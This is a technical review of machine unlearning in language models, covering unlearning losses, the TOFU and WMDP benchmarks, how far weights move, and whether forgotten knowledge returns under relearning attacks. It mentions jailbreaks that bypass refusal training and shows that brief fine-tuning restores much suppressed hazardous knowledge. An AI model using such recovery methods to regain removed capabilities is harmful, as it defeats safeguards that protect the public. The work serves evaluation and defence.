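# What unlearning changes inside a language model

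## What unlearning is meant to do, and how a language model stores and recalls a fact

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Since around 2016, researchers and policymakers have discussed it as a way to honour the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and people now also propose it for copyright disputes and dangerous knowledge. A company can delete a person's record from a database, but a language model has no such record to delete, because training spreads the effect of every document over billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Nobody can pick out the weights that belong to a single document. The company could train a new model without the document, but for a large model that costs far too much to repeat at every request. Unlearning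 is cheaper and usually consists of a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, on the finished model.

The forget set is the part of the training data whose influence should go. The retain set is the rest. The retrained reference is a model that engineers train from the start on the retain set alone, with the same procedure, and it is the ideal that unlearning tries to match. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the exact form of this goal. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so one training set yields a whole distribution of possible models. Exact unlearning requires the distribution of unlearned models to equal the distribution of retrained ones. Approximate unlearning allows a gap:

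$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le \tau$$

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model, Θ_R the retrained one, 𝓛 the distribution of each, and τ the tolerance. The distance can measure differences in the models' weights or only in their behaviour. This choice matters a great deal because two models can give nearly the same answers and still differ internally.

### Suppression and removal

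Suppression means the model stops expressing some knowledge while its weights or activations (the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes text) still contain it. Removal means the knowledge can no longer be recovered from the weights or activations by anyone.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, also distinguish removing the influence of data from a model's parameters from keeping content out of its outputs, and they argue that neither guarantees the other. A model with suppressed outputs may still hold the information, which can surface later. A developer can also retrain a model without any text that contains a certain phone number, and the new model may still produce the number because it has learned from other text what phone numbers look like. Deciding what belongs in the forget set is also hard. Someone who wants an image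 model without Spiderman has to decide whether photographs of people in Halloween costumes count. For these reasons Bogen and colleagues put "gold standard", the usual name for retraining, in quotation marks. A retrained reference model lacks the influence of particular documents. If the remaining documents contain the same fact, the reference model will still learn it, and a faithful unlearning method should leave it in place.

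For privacy, the difference between suppression and removal is partly legal. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often take it to cover trained models as well as datasets, though Bogen and colleagues describe this reading as still under debate. Suppression may be enough under a law that only forbids disclosure, but probably not under one that requires the data to be removed from the model.

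Unlearning must withstand stronger attacks when a model's weights are published. The users of a hosted chatbot see only prompts and answers, and the operator can filter both. With open weights, anyone can read the activations, edit the parameters or train the model further. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) rank unlearning by the attacker it can withstand. Behavioural suppression holds against someone who sends ordinary prompts. Weakening the internal representation makes recovery harder for someone who knows the model's design and can tune it a little. Only equivalence to a retrained model holds against someone with full access to the weights. They consider suppression adequate against verbatim copying of copyrighted text but call for full forgetting of hazardous knowledge, and they find that none of the gradient-based methods they review achieves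 it. These assignments are judgements, and one looks too lenient. For memorised personal data, they ask only for a weakened representation, which is hard to reconcile with a statute that refers to erasure.

Of the arguments for unlearning, the safety argument depends most directly on the knowledge being removed. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) note that developers protect models mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests, and that users can get around refusals with specially crafted prompts, known as jailbreaks. They argue that an unlearned model would be safer because even a successful jailbreak could not extract hazardous knowledge the model no longer had. If unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, it is safer than refusal training only to the extent that it makes the knowledge harder to reach.

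### The training objectives

Most methods fine-tune the model on a loss, a number that training tries to make small. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) for the same probability in the original model. F stands for the forget set, R for the retain set, and E for an average. Ordinary training minimises −log π_θ(y|x), which makes the correct answer more probable. Gradient ascent flips the sign on the forget set:

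$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Climbing the loss is meant to roughly undo the earlier descent. But the logarithm has no lower bound, so training can keep pushing the loss up indefinitely. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple classifier and found that the gradient stays the same size even on examples the classifier already gets wrong. In language models, they observed what they call catastrophic collapse, in which forgetting improves for a few steps, then general ability drops to zero and the output turns to gibberish.

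Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set as a counterweight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Another approach gives the model something to say in place of the answer. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, paired each forget-set question with one of a hundred versions of "I do not know the answer", written ỹ below, and trained on these pairs by likelihood:

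$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IDK}}=-\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Maini and colleagues label this "preference optimization", which is confusing, because the loss compares no preferences. The version that does so uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique for teaching chat models which of two answers people like better. It treats "I don't know" as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one:

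$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. Maini and colleagues tried DPO and found it unstable. Later studies test both variants, often calling them IdkNLL (likelihood) and IdkDPO (preference).

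Negative preference optimization (NPO), the method of Zhang and colleagues, is DPO without the preferred answer, up to a constant factor:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Its gradient on each example is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

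At the start, the two models agree, so W equals 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 1, W falls to about 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as probable as it was at the start, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. Examples that the model no longer answers therefore have less and less effect on training. For a logistic-regression model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. In practice, NPO also usually includes a retain term.

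Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which works on activations. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) describe it as training that pushes the model's hidden states towards random targets.

### TOFU, WMDP and the word "unlearning"

Much of the evidence on what these methods do comes from two benchmarks. For one of them, TOFU, Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on the full set. The task is to make a model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. The retrained reference is the same base model fine-tuned only on the other authors.

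WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) reports about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. An unlearning method does well if it lowers the model's accuracy on WMDP towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, while the model keeps its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

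A model learns TOFU's facts in five passes of fine-tuning shortly before unlearning begins, and it has no other source for them. It learns WMDP's facts during pretraining, the long first stage of training on enormous amounts of text, where they may occur in many documents that nobody has listed. Li and colleagues therefore collected stand-in texts to train on, such as biology papers from the PubMed database and material from the code-hosting site GitHub. Producing a retrained reference for TOFU takes one more fine-tuning run, while WMDP has no retrained reference. Facts learned in a few recent steps may also be stored differently in the weights from facts learned over a long pretraining, so a finding about how easily TOFU facts vanish or come back may not hold for WMDP.

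TOFU's main score, forget quality, is based on how strongly a model favours false answers to each question over a paraphrase of the true one. A statistical test compares the unlearned model with the reference on this measure, and a p-value above 0.05 is a pass, meaning that the test found no significant difference between them. Maini and colleagues tried four baselines, including gradient ascent and gradient difference, and none passed while leaving the model usable. When Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning on 20 authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed and kept most of the model's general ability. It gave fluent answers with the wrong details, whereas models tuned towards "I don't know" tended to say so even in reply to common-sense questions. A pass is still fairly weak evidence of unlearning, because the test compares only one statistic of the output and doesn't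 examine the model's interior.

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yoon and colleagues object to calling all of these methods unlearning. They would keep the term for methods that aim to match a model retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppressing the likelihood of certain outputs, RMU as obscuring internal representations, and "I don't know" tuning as training refusal. They count overwriting a fact with an invented one as knowledge editing, and put filters around an unchanged model in another group.

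Their complaint is more about evidence than vocabulary. Many studies score forgetting by how little a model's answers overlap with the true ones, so a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. Zero overlap is the wrong target because a model that has never seen any text about an author can still produce a plausible sentence about him. In TOFU, the language model Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, before it had seen any of the invented authors, and 0.98 after fine-tuning. Yoon and colleagues add the case of a developer who trains a model on another firm's mathematical reasoning without permission and later has to unlearn it. The model should stop reproducing those solutions, and if the data made it better at mathematics in general, it should also lose that improvement to the extent that the retrained reference lacks it.

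Yoon and colleagues respond to several objections. One is that users only need the system not to disclose the information. They agree that this is a legitimate aim but think it should have another name. Another objection is that nobody can retrain a frontier model just for comparison. They answer that a goal does not change because it is hard to reach, and that researchers can state which substitute they used. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, provided each qualifier comes with a stated guarantee and baseline.

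The argument is convincing for privacy, where a deletion request names particular data. It is less useful for hazardous knowledge, where the aim is for the model to lack the knowledge whatever its source. A model retrained without a chosen set of papers might still have it. Yoon and colleagues are right that WMDP accuracy cannot establish equivalence to retraining, but we can still ask whether the knowledge is in the weights without having a retrained model for comparison. To answer that, we need some account of where a model stores a fact.

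### One fact on its way through a transformer

In *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich fine-tuned a language model to forget the Harry Potter books. Given the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model continued with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the unlearned model continued with "a talking cat and a dragon".

A transformer, the design behind most modern language models, first cuts such a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector to each. From there on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds two things to it, the output A of an attention block and the output M of a feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron):

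$$x^{\ell+1}=x^{\ell}+A^{\ell}+M^{\ell}$$

Layers can only add to the residual stream, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its opposite.

Attention moves information between positions. The model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, which here belongs to "are". That word has no connection to Harry Potter, so attention blocks bring in what the model has computed at the positions of "Harry Potter" and "best friends".

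The MLP works on each position separately, and it appears to hold much of the factual knowledge. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed the account that most later work on unlearning relies on. An MLP has two weight matrices. Read the first as a list of key vectors k_j and the second as a list of value vectors v_j, one pair for each neuron. The block compares its input x with every key, passes the result through a simple non-linear function f, and obtains a coefficient m_j for each neuron. Its output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient:

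$$m_j=f(x\cdot k_j),\qquad o=\sum_j m_j v_j$$

Suppose one key matches inputs about Harry Potter and its value vector points towards "Ron", "Hermione" and "Hogwarts". If the coefficient is 4, the block adds four times that vector to the stream. If fine-tuning lowers the coefficient to 0.1, the contribution becomes forty times smaller, although the value vector has not changed. LLaMA models have three matrices in this block, but Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* that one can treat the first two together as the keys.

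Geva and colleagues tested the account on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and a key in the last layer to text about television shows. To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the model's output matrix to rank the whole vocabulary. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's strongest example in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for random guesses. In the lower layers, the two words almost never matched.

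This is good evidence that value vectors carry readable content, but it does little to show that each one holds a fact. The top word did not match in more than 96% of cases. The method also assumes that every layer uses the same vector space as the output, an assumption Geva and colleagues call naive. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top word differed from that of every value vector in it. A fact therefore looks more like the combined product of many value vectors than the content of one. The key-value reading has nevertheless held up fairly well. A 2025 study states its result in its title, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to split a model's activations into interpretable features. The key-value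 reading may not describe all models equally well. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early MLP layers play a key part in storing facts in GPT-type models, while Qwen-type models concentrate facts more in attention.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final stream vector by the output matrix, a step known as unembedding. Each token t has its own vector e_t in that matrix. If one leaves aside a final rescaling, the score of a token is

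$$\mathrm{score}(t)=e_t\cdot\Big(x^{0}+\sum_{\ell}\big(A^{\ell}+M^{\ell}\big)\Big)$$

and a last function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. A single neuron adds m_j (v_j · e_t) to the score directly. "Ron" wins if enough such terms, together with what attention delivers, point its way.

### Where unlearning could act

Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and both kinds of "I don't know" tuning use losses that depend only on output probabilities, so any change that makes "Ron" unlikely lowers the forget term, wherever in the network it happens.

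Unlearning could change the value vectors, so that the same neurons fire but add something else. This would affect what the MLP stores more directly than any of the other possible changes. But changing a few value vectors might not remove a fact if many others also contribute to it.

Fine-tuning could instead change the coefficients, either by changing the keys or by changing an earlier layer so that the input no longer matches the old keys. In both cases the value vectors stay the same, so restoring the coefficients would restore their contribution. Fine-tuning could also change attention so that information about Ron is still present at the position of "Potter" but no longer reaches "are".

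The last place unlearning could make a change is the readout, the late steps that turn the contents of the stream into words. A late layer could add a vector that cancels "Ron", or the output matrix itself could change. Hong and colleagues found that the output matrix barely changed. Its weights before and after unlearning had a cosine similarity above 0.999, where 1 means the same direction, though they concede that even so small a change might have some effect. They treated coefficients, value vectors and attention as the three serious candidates, and tested them by restoring the original version of each in an unlearned model and measuring how much of the lost knowledge returned.

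## How far the weights move, and in which layers

An unlearned model has the same architecture as the original, so anyone who holds both can subtract one set of weights from the other. The usual summary of the difference is the L2 distance. With θ_0 for the original weights, θ_u for the unlearned ones and k running over all of them,

$$d=\lVert\theta_u-\theta_0\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_k\left(\theta_{u,k}-\theta_{0,k}\right)^2}$$

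If unlearning moves one weight by 3 and another by 4 and leaves the rest alone, the distance is 5. A larger model has more terms in the sum, so distances are best compared between versions of the same model. The distance also says nothing about where the change happened. For that, researchers compute it separately for each transformer block (one layer's attention and MLP) and often divide by the size of the block's original weights W_0:

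$$d_\ell=\frac{\lVert W_u^{\ell}-W_0^{\ell}\rVert_2}{\lVert W_0^{\ell}\rVert_2}$$

A relative distance of 0.01 means that the change is 1% as large as the block itself.

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it. The update then has at most r independent directions, where r is the number of rows of A. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, measure the size of such an update as

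$$\Delta W_\ell=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,\lVert B_\ell A_\ell\rVert_F$$

The norm with subscript F is the L2 norm over all entries of the product matrix, and α is a constant that scales the update. Here r = 32 and α = 16, so the factor in front is 0.5. The total for a layer is the sum of this quantity over all its adapted matrices.

### Losses on the output mostly change late layers

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) plots the relative distance block by block for small language models trained to stop producing toxic text. It compares NPO and DPO with the paper's own method, REPO, which trains the model until its internal representations of toxic and harmless text look alike. All three methods tended to change later blocks more than earlier ones. Because the distances are relative, larger weights in the later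 blocks cannot explain this pattern. REPO changed the weights much more than the other two methods, especially from the middle of the network onward.

Sepahvand and colleagues attribute REPO's larger edits to where it applies its loss, at the last transformer block. DPO and NPO act on output probabilities, which the researchers think spreads the updates more thinly. The learning rate may also contribute. They trained REPO at two to ten times the learning rate of DPO and NPO, depending on the model, and a higher learning rate generally moves the weights further.

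The same slope appears in a method that involves no forgetting loss at all. Task arithmetic first fine-tunes the base model θ_base on the forget set alone, which gives a model θ_fgt. It then takes the difference between the two, called the task vector, and subtracts it from the model that is to forget:

$$\theta_u=\theta_0-\left(\theta_{\mathrm{fgt}}-\theta_{\mathrm{base}}\right)$$

In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) visualised this task vector for forgetting two TOFU authors with a 16-layer Llama model. They looked at three of the attention matrices in the first two layers, two middle layers and the last two, and found larger entries in deeper layers. They interpreted this as a sign that unlearning changes deeper layers more. But the task vector is the weight change from learning about those authors with its sign reversed,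 so the plot shows where ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights to learn those facts. The larger changes in late layers may therefore be a feature of fine-tuning on output probabilities in general, whether the aim is to learn or to forget.

Balaji and colleagues found the most concentrated updates. They studied three models that accept images as well as text and made them unlearn harmful answers with a loss that combined gradient ascent on the harmful answer, training towards a fixed refusal, and a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary inputs. In all three models, layers 24 to 31, the last eight of the language model, received disproportionately large updates. The researchers ran the procedure once with harmful text and once with harmful images, and the updates were distributed fairly similarly across the layers, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.71.

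The effects were much less similar. Unlearning from text also stopped nearly all harmful answers to images. But after unlearning from images, LLaVA, one of the three models, still gave harmful answers to 13.9% of text questions, according to an automatic safety classifier. Two updates can therefore change the same layers but have different effects, so a layer profile alone cannot show what a model has forgotten.

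None of these studies isolates the reason for the slope. Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each weight should change, starts where the loss is computed and passes a signal back through every earlier layer, so a loss on output probabilities reaches the whole network. One plausible reason for the slope is that late layers have few layers after them that could undo or transform what they add before it reaches the output.

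### RMU changes the layers its designers choose

RMU computes its loss on the activations of an intermediate layer, so later layers receive no gradient and cannot change. Engineers usually freeze most of the earlier layers as well. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP and trained only the MLP output matrices of layers 5 to 7, which hold the value vectors. RMU's edits are therefore early because researchers chose those layers, unlike the late updates under NPO or gradient ascent, whose position researchers found by measurement.

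RMU can sharply reduce accuracy on hazardous questions while changing the weights relatively little. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, Chen and colleagues found that RMU moved the weights of Zephyr-7B by an L2 distance of 4.7, compared with 26 to 28 for gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO. Those three methods lowered accuracy to about 25%, the level of guessing, on both the hazardous questions and the general-knowledge test MMLU, so they had broken the models rather than removed only the hazardous knowledge. RMU lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions from 44.6% to 27.0% and on MMLU by about one point.

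The layers where activations change most may not be the layers where weights change most. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that activations barely changed in the early and middle layers after unlearning but diverged sharply near the output. Sepahvand and colleagues also found that RMU changed activations mostly in later layers. Neither result shows that the later layers' weights changed, because each layer builds on the output of earlier ones, and a small edit in layer 6 can grow into a large difference in activations by layer 30.

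### Does a longer distance make unlearning last?

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr, after unlearning with RMU, for a single pass over retain data, which contained none of the forget set. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 27.0% to 42.4%, almost its level before unlearning. Researchers call this relearning, and they use it as a test because knowledge that comes back after so little training was probably never gone. One hypothesis is that RMU had not moved the weights far enough, since its edit was small and a little training reversed most of the effect.

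*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) gives the main evidence that unlearning is harder to reverse when the weights move further. The experiments used image classifiers, where the researchers could control exactly which examples a model had to forget. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten examples was around 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%, while a classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50%. Two properties of the weights predicted how well an unlearned model resisted this recovery: its L2 distance from the original model and its linear mode connectivity with it. Two models are connected in this sense if the loss stays low all along the straight line between their weights, and separated by a barrier if it rises in between. Based on these findings, Siddiqui and colleagues designed methods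 that push the weights further from the original, and these resisted relearning better than earlier methods.

The results on toxic text fit this account. REPO moved the weights further than NPO or DPO, and toxicity rose less when Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned the REPO models on ten toxic examples. On GPT-2 Medium, the toxicity score on a separate set of prompts rose from 0.206 to 0.294 for REPO and from 0.230 to 0.377 for NPO. But three methods are too few to test whether distance predicts resistance to fine-tuning, and REPO differs from the other two in its whole objective as well as in how far it moves the weights.

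Chen and colleagues tested the hypothesis on language models and concluded that distance alone is a poor guide to durability. They added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B, which moved the model 404 units from the original, nearly as far as the 443 units their own unlearning method moved it. The noisy model still answered 56.2% of the hazardous cybersecurity questions, compared with 58.3% before, and fine-tuning did not raise the figure. Its distance alone would suggest that it was almost as durable as the unlearned model, but it had forgotten hardly anything and so had little to relearn.

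The comparison also fails for real unlearning methods. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting of TOFU's invented authors by extraction strength (ES), which is high if the model can complete an answer exactly from its first few words and close to zero if it can't do so even when given most of the answer. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model for one pass over forget and retain data together and recorded how much ES rose. In a 3-billion-parameter model, NPO moved the weights by 1.5, and ES then rose by 0.198. Selective pruning, an earlier method that zeroes the weights of neurons more active on forget data than on retain data, moved the weights more than a hundred times as far, by 192, but gave no extra protection against relearning, as ES rose by 0.257.

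The retrained reference, which never saw the authors, lies a few times further from the original model than four of the unlearning methods do, but far closer than pruned models. On the smaller TOFU model, with 1 billion parameters, its distance from the original was about 3. The average was 0.57 to 0.88 for gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, and 81 to 121 for pruning. The retrained model's ES rose by less than 0.01 under the same test. Linear mode connectivity did no better than distance as a general predictor. At the 1-billion size, Chen and colleagues found no barrier for 42 of the 46 models they checked, so barriers could not be used to rank those 42.

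### Measuring where the change lands

Chen and colleagues propose that an edit lasts if it falls on weights that matter for the forget set and spares those that matter for the retain set. To test this, they define the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). In a weight matrix W, the entry W_ij multiplies input j and adds the result to output i. Let x_j^f be the typical size of input j when the original model reads forget data, and x_j^r its size on retain data. The importance of each weight for the two sets is then

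$$\mathcal{F}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{f}}{x_j^{r}+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal{R}_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^{r}}{x_j^{f}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight scores high on 𝓕 if it is large and its input is much stronger on forget data than on retain data. Let D be the list of squared changes, (ΔW_ij)². FRAG compares D with both lists of importances by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists have the same shape and ignores their size:

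$$\mathrm{FRAG}=\cos(\mathcal{F},D)-\cos(\mathcal{R},D)$$

Suppose, for example, that there are only two weights, both of size 1. The input to the first has strength 4 on forget data and 1 on retain data, and these strengths are reversed for the second. Then 𝓕 = (4, 0.25) and 𝓡 = (0.25, 4). If unlearning moves only the first weight, by 1, then D = (1, 0), and its cosines with 𝓕 and 𝓡 are 0.998 and 0.062, which gives a FRAG of 0.94. If it moves only the second weight, by 3, the distance is three times as large but FRAG is −0.94. If it moves both by 1, the two cosines are equal and FRAG is 0. The second edit looks most durable when judged by distance, but the first looks most durable when judged by FRAG.

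Without the subtraction, FRAG would have ranked noise above the method of Chen and colleagues. Noise spread over all the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B had a cosine of about 0.38 with 𝓕, compared with only 0.22 for the method. But the noise was just as well aligned with 𝓡, so its final score was 0.004, while the method scored 0.092. Both scores are small because a large network spreads importance over a huge number of weights.

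The reason to expect FRAG to predict relearning lies in how gradients work. If a layer computes y_i = Σ_j W_ij x_j, the gradient of the loss ℒ with respect to a single weight is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_i}\;x_j$$

If a weight's input x_j is zero on all of the fine-tuning data, the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't move. So if an edited weight's input is nonzero on forget data but zero on retain data, no amount of fine-tuning will undo the edit as long as that input stays zero.

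Chen and colleagues note that the argument holds only for small steps, since an inactive input may become active once other weights have moved. They also note that it is weaker if the fine-tuning data include the forget set, because those examples activate the inputs that retain data leave inactive. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on both sets generally recovered more in their experiments than fine-tuning on the retain set alone. The argument has two further limits. First, inputs are rarely completely inactive, and AdamW, the optimiser they used, scales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradient, so a small input slows a weight's movement less than the formula suggests. Second, even if the edited weight doesn't move, fine-tuning can change other weights so that they supply the missing answer.

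*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) examines activations rather than weights to explain why further training easily undoes unlearning. It finds that unlearning mainly changes activation directions shared by many inputs, and that these changes are easy to reverse.

### How well alignment predicts recovery

Chen and colleagues compared FRAG and distance on 30 unlearned TOFU models, made with five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of language model. They left out models that had collapsed. For each predictor, they computed Spearman's rank correlation with the rise in ES after fine-tuning on forget and retain data. A correlation of −1 would mean that models with higher scores always recovered less, and 0 would mean that the score did not predict recovery. They report −0.78 for FRAG and −0.36 for distance. They had designed one of the five methods themselves,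 on the same principle as FRAG, so they repeated the test on the 24 models made with the other four. The correlations were then −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

The individual results that Chen and colleagues list in an appendix reproduce their correlations for distance but not for FRAG. Ranking the 24 models by the listed distances gives correlations of −0.36 for the smaller language model and 0.13 for the larger one, exactly as they report. Ranking them by the listed FRAG scores gives about −0.3 for each, where they report −0.85 and −0.71. Rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the gap. By the recalculated correlations, FRAG does no better than distance on the smaller model, though it still does better on the larger one.

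Most of what remains comes from the contrast between pruning and the other methods. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU make dense updates, changing many weights by tiny amounts, and all have FRAG scores close to zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG separates dense updates from selective ones much better than it ranks the dense ones. Among the dense methods, their averages even reverse the expected pattern, since RMU has the highest FRAG score on both language models and also shows the most recovery.

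Comparisons at similar distances are better evidence that placement matters. On the smaller model, selective pruning moved the weights by 86.3, and ES rose by 0.173 after relearning. The method of Chen and colleagues moved them by 89.1, and ES rose by 0.079. At distances of about 120, ES rose by 0.144 with selective pruning and 0.049 with Chen and colleagues' method. The comparison is imperfect because their method had also done more damage to the model's general ability at both distances.

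### Pruning the weights that matter for forgetting

That method is Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP). It involves no training. For each row of a weight matrix, which holds all the weights that feed one output, FRP ranks the entries by their importance for the forget set, by their importance for the retain set and by their size, and combines the ranks into one score:

$$S_{ij}=\mathrm{rank}(\mathcal{F}_{ij})-\beta\,\mathrm{rank}(\mathcal{R}_{ij})+\lambda\,\mathrm{rank}(|W_{ij}|)$$

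It then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, usually 3% of those in the MLPs. A larger β protects the retain set more. The last term gives large weights higher scores, since deleting a weight close to zero would change little.

Pruning moves the weights so far because it sets each deleted weight to zero, which changes it by its full size. In the 1-billion-parameter model, 3% of the MLP weights is roughly 24 million, and a distance of 111 means that a typical deleted weight had a size of about 0.02. A dense method that moves a billion weights by a total distance of 0.57 changes each of them by about 0.00002.

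The table gives the averages that Chen and colleagues report for this model over forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors. Utility is a combined score for how well the model still performs on everything it was meant to keep.

| Method | L2 distance | FRAG × 100 | ES after unlearning | Rise in ES after relearning | Utility after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 3.0 | – | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.596 |
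| Gradient ascent | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.315 | 0.199 |
| Gradient difference | 0.57 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.318 | 0.498 |
| NPO | 0.75 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 0.205 | 0.487 |
| RMU | 0.77 | 0.004 | 0.105 | 0.637 | 0.561 |
| Selective pruning | 120.6 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.113 | 0.486 |
| FRP, β = 0 | 111.5 | 3.159 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.384 |
| FRP, β = 0.15 | 81.4 | 3.020 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.494 |

FRP with β = 0 recovers the least of all the unlearning methods, but its utility is only 0.384, about a third below the retrained reference's. Raising β to 0.15 increases utility to 0.494, about the same as selective pruning's, but removes most of FRP's advantage (0.102 against 0.113 for selective pruning). The advantage is clearer on the 3-billion-parameter model, where ES rose by 0.102 for a version of FRP with a utility of 0.555 and by 0.257 for selective pruning with a utility of 0.589.

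Unlearning hazardous knowledge with FRP also substantially reduced general performance. On Qwen2.5-14B, FRP lowered MMLU accuracy from 78.8% to 66.8%. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 58.3% to 42.9%, and it stayed at 41.7% after fine-tuning on retain data. RMU lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point, but it lowered accuracy on the cybersecurity questions only to 47.9%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 55.2%. Even after FRP, the model scored far above chance on these questions, so much of the knowledge remained available.

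This kind of damage can make any unlearning method look durable. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested relearning on eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had unlearned WMDP. Versions whose internal structure had changed greatly for general content recovered little, because their general behaviour had already collapsed. Across all eleven, versions whose structure had changed more for the forgotten material tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65). The RMU version, whose structure had changed little for general content, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy.

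FRP's models had not collapsed, but they also regained the forgotten answers with longer fine-tuning. After FRP had removed 20 TOFU authors from the 1-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues trained it further on forget and retain data. ES rose from 0.062 after unlearning to 0.120 after one pass over the data, 0.318 after five and 0.752 after ten. After ten passes, RMU reached 0.999 and NPO 0.820. The retrained reference model, which had not been trained on these authors before, reached only 0.365.

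## What remains of a concept in the MLP weights

The distance between a model's weights before and after unlearning shows how much they changed, but not what they contained. Researchers can check their content more directly by projecting each value vector, which an MLP neuron adds to the residual stream, onto the vocabulary to see which words it promotes. If a model has lost a concept, no value vector should still promote that concept's words.

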